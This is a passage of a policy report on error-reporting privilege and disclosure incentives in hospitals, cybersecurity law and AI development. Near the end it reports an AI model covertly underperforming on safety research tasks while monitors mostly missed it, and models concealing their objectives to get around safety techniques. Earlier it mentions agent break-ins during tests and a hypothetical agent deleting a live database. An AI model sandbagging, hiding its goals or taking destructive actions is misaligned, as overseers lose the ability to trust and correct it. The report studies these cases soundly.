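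The federal privilege has been contested in Florida because the state's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". A Jacksonville hospital argued that the privilege overrode that right, and lost in the Supreme Court of Florida's *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). The court held that the records were not privileged because Florida law required hospitals to create and maintain them, according to the petition that Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida (2017) then filed with the US Supreme Court. According to Justia's summary, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), a hospital could not shield such records simply by choosing where to file them. Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

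Other courts have since ruled more favorably for hospitals. A doctor suing her former employer, BayCare, for discrimination asked for its quality files and referral logs. The trial judge ordered BayCare to produce them unless it could show it kept them for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organization. The 11th Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, found no such requirement in the act, so a document can serve several purposes and still be privileged.

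In *Tallahassee Memorial v. Wiles*, a dispute over an incident report, Florida's First District Court of Appeal went further. It ruled that federal law prevails where a hospital cannot obey both the act and the state constitution, according to the law firm Post & Schell. One judge dissented. A cautious hospital will therefore keep two files, a plain account for the state and a separate analysis for its patient safety organization.

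### What hospital staff say they fear

In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005) surveyed hospital chief executives and chief operating officers in six states and got answers from 203 of 320 hospitals. Among respondents, 69% thought a mandatory, nonconfidential reporting system would discourage staff from reporting errors inside the hospital, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits.

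These predictions come from people whose hospitals would face the lawsuits, and they may become less pessimistic with experience of public reporting. In states that already published reports, 22% of the leaders were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. However, such laws may have been easier to pass in states where hospital leaders were already less worried about disclosure.

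Weissman and colleagues also asked hospital leaders how their hospitals would handle hypothetical errors. Over 90% said they would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said they would report a moderate or minor injury, even when they would tell the patient about it.

Many US hospital workers already feared blame before a jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught in 2022. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) summarises a 2021 survey of 191,977 US hospital workers, in which more than 45% felt their mistakes were held against them and more than 59% worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel file.

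### Two prosecutions

In December 2017 Vaught, who worked at a hospital in Nashville, gave a 75-year-old patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught told her manager immediately. The hospital fired her, and it did not tell the county medical examiner that the death involved an error, according to *The Call to Decriminalize Medication Errors*. An anonymous tip led to a federal investigation in 2018, and prosecutors then charged her. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and she received three years' probation.

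Her report did not start the criminal case, so the case is a poor example of enforcement after disclosure. But nurses saw a colleague admit her error at once, then lose her job and licence and nearly go to prison. Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. All of them thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Kentucky responded to the case in 2024 by giving health workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors.

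UK doctors have to write about their mistakes as part of their training and appraisals. In 2015 a jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. Pulse's *Over half of GPs change or stop reflections following Bawa-Garba case* reported that her written reflections had informed the experts who testified at her trial. In January 2018 the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, persuaded a court to strike her off after its own tribunal had let her keep practising, but an appeal court reversed that in August.

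Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, asked its readers about this in April 2018. Of the 682 who answered, 351 said they had stopped writing reflections or changed how they wrote them. One now left out dates and patients' ages. Another would discuss a case with her appraiser but not write about it, and a third would record only positive reflections. Breach lawyers tell investigators to do much the same. The survey asked about behaviour and not just intentions, but the answers were self-reported, angry readers may have been more likely to respond, and "changed" could include very small changes.

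The GMC said it would never use reflections in its own investigations, but it couldn't stop the courts from using them and asked the government to protect them by law. The risk of prosecution was very small. *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter* puts the number of such cases at less than one a year. Yet according to *I feel many of my reflections are forced*, trainees were still citing Bawa-Garba years later as a reason to edit what they wrote.

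### Did people report less?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled before-and-after study of error reporting around either case. Routine figures don't show the lasting fall in reporting that many people predicted.

| Measure | Year before | Year of the ruling or verdict | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious events that US hospitals reported to the Joint Commission | 1,067 | 1,296 | 1,358 |
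| Pennsylvania hospital reports per 1,000 patient days | About 29.5 | 27.9 | 30.9 |
| Incidents reported in England, July to September | 485,156 | 488,242 | 548,761 |

The figures come from the *Sentinel Event Data 2023 Annual Review* (2024) by The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. They are relevant here because reporting to the commission is voluntary, but hospitals file the reports, not individual nurses. The increase also began in 2021, before the Vaught verdict, and the commission warns in *Now available* against inferring trends from these numbers.

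Pennsylvania's figures are better because they adjust for the number of patients treated. The reporting rate fell by 5.4% in 2022, but Kepner, a data scientist at the state's Patient Safety Authority, notes that this was the third fall in a row, so the decline began before the verdict. Reporting then recovered. In 2023, medication errors' share of all reports grew more than that of any other type (Kepner and Jones, 2024, *Patient Safety Trends in 2023*), the opposite of what we would expect if nurses had become afraid to admit mistakes like Vaught's. But Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report and keeps the reports confidential, so nurses in a state with weaker protection might have reacted differently.

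Incident reporting in England barely grew in the year of the Bawa-Garba ruling and then rose by 12.4%. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2020) attributes the later increase partly to better reporting and partly to changes in when hospitals submitted their data. These totals include reports from all staff, and doctors may account for only a small share. *How often do doctors report serious clinical incidents?* examined records from two hospitals between 2011 and 2019 and found that doctors reported very few of the harmful incidents throughout. At one hospital, doctors below consultant level had reported two deaths in six years. If doctors rarely report incidents, their reporting has little room to fall, and a national count of incidents cannot show whether they write less candid reflections.

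### When owning up costs less

The hospital leaders in Weissman's survey assumed that openness leads to lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system tried being open, with a program fully in place by 2003. When a patient was harmed, it investigated, explained what had happened, and offered an apology and compensation if it judged that its care was at fault. It defended care it thought was reasonable.

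*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares 1,131 claims from before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Average monthly liability costs fell by about 60%. In the earlier model of disclosure, this would mean that candour reduced the follow-on cost, C, without any promise from a regulator.

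The study covers one health system and has no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The system also employed and insured its own doctors, so one organisation could decide to admit fault and pay. In 2018, a stronger study by Kachalia and other researchers compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other measures didn't clearly change, and liability didn't worsen at any of them. Disclosing errors and offering compensation probably doesn't raise a hospital's costs, but Michigan's large savings may not be typical.

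Apology laws offer less protection. By 2019, 39 states had passed laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence, but most cover only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied eight years of claims against 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made no substantial difference for those who did.

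A likely reason is that a patient can learn from an apology about an error she hadn't suspected. She can't quote the apology in court, but she now knows to ask for her records and hire an expert. Patients may be more likely to suspect an error when surgery goes wrong, so an apology from a surgeon would reveal less. McMichael and colleagues could not see which doctors apologised, so they measured the effect of the laws and not of the apologies.

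AI developers often know about harm that the victim has not noticed, like a doctor whose patient does not suspect an error. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July 2026 had not noticed the break-ins, and they would still have learned of them from Anthropic's notice even if a rule had kept that notice out of court. An offer to pay for repairs might do more to prevent a lawsuit, at least where the damage is small enough to pay for.

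### Does privilege hide the truth from patients?

Injured patients object that the hospital knows why they were hurt and won't tell them. Its analysis may be the only document that connects, for example, a missed warning to a shortage of nurses, and a family that can't afford an expert may never discover that connection. Supporters of privilege reply that it protects the analysis, not the facts. They argue that patients lose nothing, because without protection the hospital might never have written the analysis.

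That reply is mostly right about the chart and the drug cabinet's log, but the line between privileged and unprivileged material is less clear than it suggests. The act also protects data and oral statements that the hospital gathers for its patient safety organization. A nurse might tell an investigator the morning after an error that she was covering two wards, but she may have forgotten this when a lawyer questions her three years later. The lawyer can still legally seek that fact, but her statement to the investigator, which is the best record of it, is privileged.

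The reply also holds only if the patient knows there is something to look for. In the Vaught case, the hospital left the error out of its report to the medical examiner, and the authorities later learned of it from an anonymous tip. Privilege is much easier to defend when the hospital must also tell the patient that an error happened, and the act does not prevent the hospital from doing so.

### An agent's log and the company's explanation

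Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to clear old files from its cloud account, and the agent deletes a live database. No US law gives AI developers an equivalent privilege, but a similar one would divide the documents like this:

| Document | Closest hospital equivalent | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's commands and permissions | Medical record | No |
| Incident report that a state requires | State-required error report | No |
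| Engineers' analysis of why it happened, written for an outside safety organisation and sent to it | Root-cause analysis | Yes |
| The safety organisation's own notes | Patient safety organization's work | Yes |

The customer could use the log to prove what the agent did and when. The customer could not use an engineer's statement that the team had discussed a confirmation step in March and decided against it, but could still question the engineer about that decision or obtain an email from March. Protecting the safety organisation's notes would also help evaluators such as METR, whose records the FTC planned to seek.

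An agent's log can reveal more than a patient's chart because many models write out their reasoning before they act. The log may include the agent's stated reasons for thinking the database was disposable. This text belongs with the original records, even though it resembles analysis, because the system produced it during the event and not afterwards for a safety organisation. It may not accurately explain why the model acted, which is one reason the engineers' analysis is still useful.

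Capability findings are harder to divide into facts and analysis. When a developer tests whether a model can help build a pathogen, the transcripts and scores are the facts, and the judgement that a novice could use the model's answers is the analysis. But much of a finding's value lies in that judgement, and an outsider with 10,000 transcripts and no biologist would learn little from them. A developer could also commission the whole test for the safety organisation, and under wording like the 2005 act's, the scores might then be privileged as data assembled for reporting. A law for AI would have to class test results as original records wherever the developer ran the test, or the most alarming scores could become privileged.

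## Cybersecurity: required breach notices and limits on their use

In early 2005 the US data broker ChoicePoint wrote to about 35,000 Californians to tell them that criminals posing as customers had bought their personal records. California was then the only state that required such letters. The criminals had also bought records of people in other states, but ChoicePoint wrote to about 110,000 more people only after officials in those states protested.

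The following year ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million penalty to the FTC, plus $5 million for victims, for failing to check who its customers were. Other states copied California's law, with Alabama the last in 2018. Aviation and medicine still depend heavily on people voluntarily reporting their own mistakes, but in cybersecurity, lawmakers made many of the notices compulsory and later restricted how officials may use some of them.

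| Law | Who receives the information | Status in early December 2026 | Limit on use against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | People whose data leaked, and often the attorney general | In force in all 50 states | Generally none |
| SEC incident rule (2023) | Investors and the public | In force, but under review | None |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA, 2022) | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Duty waiting for a final rule | Strong |
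| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Government and other companies, voluntarily | Expires 11 December unless Congress renews it | Partial |
| German data protection law | The data protection regulator, and sometimes the people affected | In force | No use in fine proceedings without consent |

The state laws generally apply when customers' personal information leaks, not when an attack disrupts a company's operations, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Incident Reporting Act of 2021* (2022), a report on an early version of CIRCIA. Under these laws, an attack could shut down a pipeline for a week without the operator having to notify anyone.

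A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires companies to disclose any cybersecurity incident that is material, meaning that it matters to investors. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, and must file within four business days of deciding that it is. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* reports that five banking groups have petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule, and that SEC chairman Paul Atkins has opened a wider review of corporate disclosure.

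CIRCIA will require companies in critical infrastructure, such as energy and health care, to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency sent a draft to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the draft is not public, so nobody outside government knows exactly which companies it will cover.

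### What CIRCIA's clause blocks

Suppose hackers break into an electricity company through a remote login that lacked two-factor authentication, which the company's state regulator requires. The company reports the attack to CISA and explains how the hackers got in.

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it. If the state regulator's only source is the company's report to CISA, the regulator cannot fine the company for the missing login protection.

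If one of the regulator's own inspectors finds the same login during a routine audit, the regulator can fine the company in full. It can also act on a customer's complaint or a newspaper story. The clause therefore restricts how the report can be used but gives no immunity for the violation. It is less clear what happens if an official reads the report and then sends an inspector to look at remote logins. The inspector's finding did not come solely from the report, but the decision to send the inspector did, and a court might have to decide whether that counts as using the report to regulate.

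The clause and the provisions around it leave several other openings:

- A regulator can escape the bar by expressly letting companies use the CISA report to meet its own reporting requirement.
- Officials can use reports when they write or implement cybersecurity regulations.
- Federal agencies can use a report to investigate and prosecute crimes arising out of the incident. The text does not limit this to crimes by the hackers.
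- Customers can still sue over the breach. The law blocks only lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting.

Nobody can use the report as evidence in court or before a regulator, or demand it in a lawsuit. The same protection covers drafts and other records that the company created solely to prepare the report. Server logs and ordinary emails remain available. An engineer's analysis would be protected only if it was created solely to prepare the report. This requirement is stricter than the test the 11th Circuit applied to hospital records.

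In the earlier model of disclosure, a company that stayed silent faced a one-in-five chance of a $100 million sanction, for an average cost of $20 million. If a regulator could freely use the company's report, reporting would cost $98 million, which is the sanction plus $3 million in follow-on costs minus $5 million in benefits. With a use restriction, the regulator would still have a one-in-five chance of finding the violation independently, so reporting would cost $18 million on average, $2 million less than silence. If inspectors could use the report as a lead and this raised their chance to 30%, reporting would cost $28 million, more than silence. Whether the restriction makes reporting worthwhile could therefore depend on how strictly courts limit the use of such leads.

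A company can also lose the protection by not answering CISA. The agency may first ask a company for information, and an answer gets the same treatment as a report. If the company doesn't answer, CISA can subpoena it and pass signs of wrongdoing to regulators or the Attorney General.

If the clause were copied unchanged, it would help an AI developer less than the developer might expect. When a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim may be the one that reports to CISA. The bar on regulation protects the covered company, not the source of the attack. Federal agencies could use the victim's report only for listed purposes, but those include prosecuting crimes that arose from the incident.

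### Older and foreign versions

The 2015 information-sharing law protects companies that voluntarily share technical signs of an attack, such as the internet addresses that hackers used. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 2029*, the spending bill that contained the law, bars any government from using these signs to regulate the "lawful activities" of the company that shared them. CIRCIA's clause is not limited to lawful activities, so it protects more on this point. The 2015 law suits information about an attacker, which rarely incriminates the company that shares it.

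The law's protection has been unreliable lately. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. After further extensions, a stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will accept a long-term renewal only with an added provision on speech. Banking groups warned in 2025 that a lapse could discourage sharing. The six weeks without the law could provide only a weak test of that warning, because companies had reason to expect Congress to restore it.

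Germany limits how authorities can use the breach notices that companies are required to file. EU data protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Section 43 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act bars authorities from using that notice in a fine proceeding against the company without its consent, and section 42 has a similar rule for criminal cases. These rules protect against self-incrimination, since the state could otherwise force a company to report its own violation and then use the report to fine it. Lawyers disagree about whether a national parliament can limit EU fines in this way. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

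The German rule doesn't stop fines when the facts are available elsewhere. In 2018 the chat site Knuddels reported that hackers had taken the passwords and email addresses of about 330,000 users. The site had stored the passwords in readable form. The hackers had put stolen data online, so the breach would have become public without the report. The regulator in Baden-Württemberg fined Knuddels €20,000 for poor security. The maximum was at least €10 million, and the regulator said the company's openness had counted in its favour.

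### Uber: hiding a second breach

The criminal case against Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, began with a breach that Uber had disclosed. Hackers obtained drivers' data in 2014, and Uber reported this in early 2015. The FTC then investigated and demanded details of any other unauthorised access to personal data. In November 2016, ten days after Sullivan testified to the agency, hackers emailed him about another breach, in which they had obtained data on about 57 million passengers and drivers.

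Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for finding flaws, and had them sign agreements stating falsely that they had taken no data. Uber did not tell the FTC about the breach, which a new chief executive disclosed a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

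Sullivan was convicted of hiding a breach from an agency that was already investigating Uber, so the conviction gives an AI developer under FTC investigation a strong reason not to hide anything the agency has asked for. It has much less bearing on a developer that nobody has questioned. But the events before the conviction are among the clearest signs of a chilling effect in any of these fields. Uber disclosed one breach, an investigation followed, and prosecutors argued that Sullivan hid the next breach to keep it from the investigators. Federal prosecutors declined to charge Uber, citing its new management's decision to investigate and disclose the breach, though belatedly, but the states collected $148 million from the company.

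### SolarWinds: a promise on a website

In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of US agencies and large companies. SolarWinds announced the attack within days of learning about it. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The SEC relied heavily on a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds had posted on its website years earlier, which described strong passwords and tight control of access. In internal messages and presentations, staff had complained about weaknesses in both.

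In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the announcement, because SolarWinds had conveyed how serious the attack was and had barely started its investigation. He allowed the claim about the website to proceed, but the SEC dropped it in November 2025 with no penalty, saying its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of other cases. SolarWinds had already paid $26 million to settle with shareholders.

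The ruling should reassure companies that disclose early with incomplete facts, though one trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The case was more alarming for staff who write candid internal assessments. The SEC needed their complaints to argue that claims on the company's website were false. A company could avoid that comparison without making anyone safer, by removing the claims or discouraging the complaints instead of fixing the weakness.

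### The 2024 settlements

Four companies that had used the infected SolarWinds software settled with the SEC in October 2024 over how they described their own breaches. None admitted or denied the findings.

| Company | What the SEC objected to | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Called the risk hypothetical after hackers had taken gigabytes of its data | $4 million |
| Avaya | Mentioned access to a "limited number" of emails but not to at least 145 shared files | $1 million |
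| Check Point | Described the intrusion only in generic terms | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | Left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

In these cases, the SEC penalized companies for poor disclosure, not for being hacked, and an accurate account would have avoided the charges. Two of the SEC's five commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was second-guessing companies over details that didn't matter to investors. They warned that companies would respond by filling their reports with trivia.

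Avaya and Mimecast had volunteered some information. In April 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors cannot sue under the main securities-fraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. A company with no duty to disclose is therefore safer saying nothing than telling half the story. The 2023 rule largely removes this advantage for material incidents, because staying silent about them also breaks the rule. The advantage remains for most AI capability findings. A system card that mentions a biology test but plays down the result could be a half-truth, while a card that omits the test might not be.

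The SEC had tried leniency before these cases. In 2021 it asked companies it believed were affected by the SolarWinds attack to come forward, and promised not to pursue certain disclosure failures by those that did. It also asked about other breaches since October 2019, which the promise did not cover, so companies that answered in full got little protection. Reuters reported in September 2021 that executives feared their answers would expose them to new liability.

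### What companies withhold, and what they write

The best data on withheld cyberattacks come from *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, 2018), which compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was uncovered. For a company worth $10 billion, those are losses of about $70 million and $360 million.

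Amir and colleagues conclude that managers hide the more severe attacks. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. This fits the theory in which unravelling stops partway. But the larger fall in share price for withheld attacks may partly be a penalty for hiding them, so severity may not explain all of it. The study also misses attacks that nobody uncovered.

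Requiring breach notices does raise the number of reports. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office received about 14,000 breach reports in the first year after EU data protection rules took effect in May 2018, up from about 3,300 the year before. It closed over 12,000 of them, and fewer than 0.5% of those led to a fine or a required improvement plan. Many reports were unnecessary, and early on about a third of callers to the office's breach line had nothing they needed to report. Commenters on CIRCIA likewise feared that a broad definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026).

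Breach notices have become less detailed. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that tracks breaches, found that only about a third of notices in 2022 gave details of both the attack and its victims, less than half the share in 2019. Every state already required breach notices in 2019, so the requirement alone can't explain the drop. Lawyers' caution about lawsuits is a plausible cause, and would be consistent with their habit of keeping breach investigators from writing full reports.

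Companies file quickly under the SEC's rule but disclose little about an incident's impact. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed 75 filings by 48 companies from roughly the rule's first year. Companies made 78% of them within eight days of discovering the incident, but fewer than 10% of the filings described its material impact. Early filings are bound to be incomplete, and some companies filed updates later. The review also didn't compare these companies with similar ones outside the rule, so it can't show whether they would have disclosed more without the rule.

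In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to use the form's mandatory section only for incidents they had judged material. Over the next two years, 29 companies used that section and 50 disclosed incidents through a voluntary one, according to a tracker by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton that American Banker cites. Companies thus kept disclosing voluntarily after the duty took effect and after the 2024 settlements. Some of the 50 may have disclosed early through the voluntary section so they could put off deciding whether the incident was material.

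The SEC also requires each company to describe every year how it manages cyber risk. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking groups say that these descriptions have grown alike, partly because companies copy their peers. The groups want the requirement abolished, which gives them a reason to call it useless, but anyone can check their claim against the filings. They also object to the rule on incident notices, according to a summary on the law blog freewritings.law. Companies can face shareholder lawsuits over an incomplete early filing, and the groups argue that the rule makes companies disclose prematurely, which helps investors less.

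A developer reporting a capability finding under a similar duty would have the same incentive to be brief, and brevity would do more damage. A bank's customer can change a password after reading a two-line notice, but a vaccine laboratory or software maintainer can't prepare for a dangerous model without knowing which tasks it can perform, how reliably, and with how much human help.

### Why breaches are easier to police

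The attacker knows about a breach and may want to publicise it. Stolen data turns up for sale, and customers notice fraud on their accounts. One ransomware gang reported its victim to the SEC to increase the pressure to pay, a case the banks cite in their petition. Authorities enforcing a breach duty therefore get tips from outside the company, as the withheld attacks in Amir and colleagues' data show, but a capability finding rarely produces such tips.

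A duty to report dangerous capabilities would also need a trigger. State breach laws have a fairly objective one, which is whether someone took customers' records. The SEC's deadline instead starts when the company decides that an incident is material, which leaves room for delay. Deciding whether a model "meaningfully" helps a novice build a weapon takes at least as much judgement, and a developer could delay reporting by calling a result preliminary and ordering another test. A regulator could instead use a fixed trigger, such as a set score on a named test, but the developer would then have to run that test, and the regulator would have to update the score as models change every few months.

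## What AI developers have published since enforcement began

OpenAI and Anthropic kept publishing unflattering findings about their models after the FTC's investigation became public on 30 September 2026. Enforcement may still have made them more cautious in ways that are hard to detect. Developers also had other reasons to hold back, and some were already disclosing less before the investigation began.

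### Disclosure in 2025

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The fall in 2025 reversed more than four-fifths of the previous year's gain.

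Changes in the index explain part of both movements. In 2024 companies could submit their own reports for the first time, and companies that submit reports score considerably higher. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI received 14. Harder questions and new low scorers would lower the average even if no company had become more secretive.

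The index is only a loose guide to how much companies publish about dangerous capabilities. A company can lose points for hiding its training data, for example, which it might do because of copyright lawsuits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle in 2025, and the index's researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

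In July 2023 the FTC drew on OpenAI's GPT-4 system card to write a demand for documents. The average score on the index then rose by 21 points between the next two editions, which is weak evidence against a chilling effect.

Several system cards were late or missing in 2025:

- OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes reports from web searches, in early February and published its card about three weeks later.
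- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a card about three weeks later.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

Haste explains the late cards better than fear of enforcement does, because a company afraid of what a card might reveal would gain little by publishing it three weeks late.

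Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report with every new frontier model. A developer that stopped publishing would be breaking the law, so counting model cards is now a less useful way to detect a chilling effect, which is more likely to appear in their contents.

### Ten weeks before and after

Walker (2026) reported the investigation in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on the day the FTC confirmed it. The table lists prominent safety disclosures that developers made or permitted within about ten weeks before or after that date, excluding system cards and routine research.

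| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | Known delay or omission |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach | The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient |
| 30 July | Anthropic on three break-ins during tests | Published six days after finding them |
| August | Anthropic's risk report | The public version left out doubts in the private one |
| September | OpenAI on six further incidents | None known |
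| September | Anthropic's follow-up on the July break-ins | None known |
| 9 October | Anthropic on the visa applications and other cases | Published one to two weeks after finding the applications; gave less detail than usual |
| 4 November | OpenAI on a model that underperformed on safety research | None known |
| 5 November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
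| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI on weak cryptography | Left out methods and dates of discovery |

OpenAI's November report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, is the best sign that disclosure continued. OpenAI published it three weeks after the day the FTC sent its demand and eight states sued the company. OpenAI had given its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and some as work on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing, with no statement in its output that it was holding back. OpenAI also reported that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause.

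But the report had little to do with consumers, so it gave the states little they could use in court. OpenAI might be much more reluctant to publish a test showing that ChatGPT often gives bad advice to suicidal teenagers.

Developers published five disclosures before enforcement began and four after, which suggests little change, but these numbers are too small to rule out a large one. If the expected number had halved, from five to two and a half, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing four or more. The disclosures also influenced one another. For example, OpenAI's July announcement led Anthropic to search its own records.

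The later disclosures seem to leave out more. Anthropic withheld details in October partly because the affected organisations asked it to, and the companies kept their cryptographic methods secret because attackers could use them. Withholding this information does little to protect the developers in court.

The starting date is also uncertain. The FTC opened its investigation in the summer, so the companies may have known about it weeks before the public did. The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests in August, and the White House's task force issued its directive on 9 October. If developers became more cautious in August, a comparison that starts on 30 September would include that caution in the baseline.

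### What Anthropic let METR publish

METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had given METR extensive internal data and kept the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on it.

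METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing confidential information. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations.

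Earlier assessments involved less redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents acting against their developers at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was based partly on a copy of an Anthropic report that included five passages missing from the public version.

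Two things other than a chilling effect could explain the increase. METR was asking a more commercially sensitive question in November, since evidence about why a company is improving so quickly would help a rival more than most safety results would. METR also saw a great deal of evidence, so there was more to redact. If an evaluator can discuss nine of ten important pieces of evidence one time and 20 of 50 the next, the share withheld rises from 10% to 60%, even though readers learn more than twice as much.

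Redaction is also poor protection from the FTC, which can demand the full evidence from Anthropic or METR. A developer worried mainly about investigators would do better to withhold the evidence from METR or never write it down. Redaction does keep the evidence from competitors, so Anthropic's stated reason is believable. It may also keep some evidence from a plaintiff who has not yet sued, so the legal motive remains possible.

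Anthropic also let METR publish criticism that could hurt the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

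METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also came out on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A plaintiff could use the two versions of the August report much as the SEC used SolarWinds' website and internal messages. But the guarded wording came before the FTC's investigation was public and the fuller account came afterwards, the reverse of what a chilling effect would produce.

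Evaluators have also kept at least some of their access. METR published both reviews five weeks after CBS News reported that the FTC would seek information from it. METR has also published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face breach. But developers had probably agreed to some of this work before they knew that METR's records might interest the FTC. The next round of agreements will be a better test of whether developers now share less.

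### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period. It confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC on 1 June, and on 26 October it publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which has to set out the main risks to investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, four and a half times as many as in Meta's filing.

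Some of these warnings are close to safety findings. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company says this may make it less able to measure how well its models are aligned. It also warns that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine its safety research, and that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

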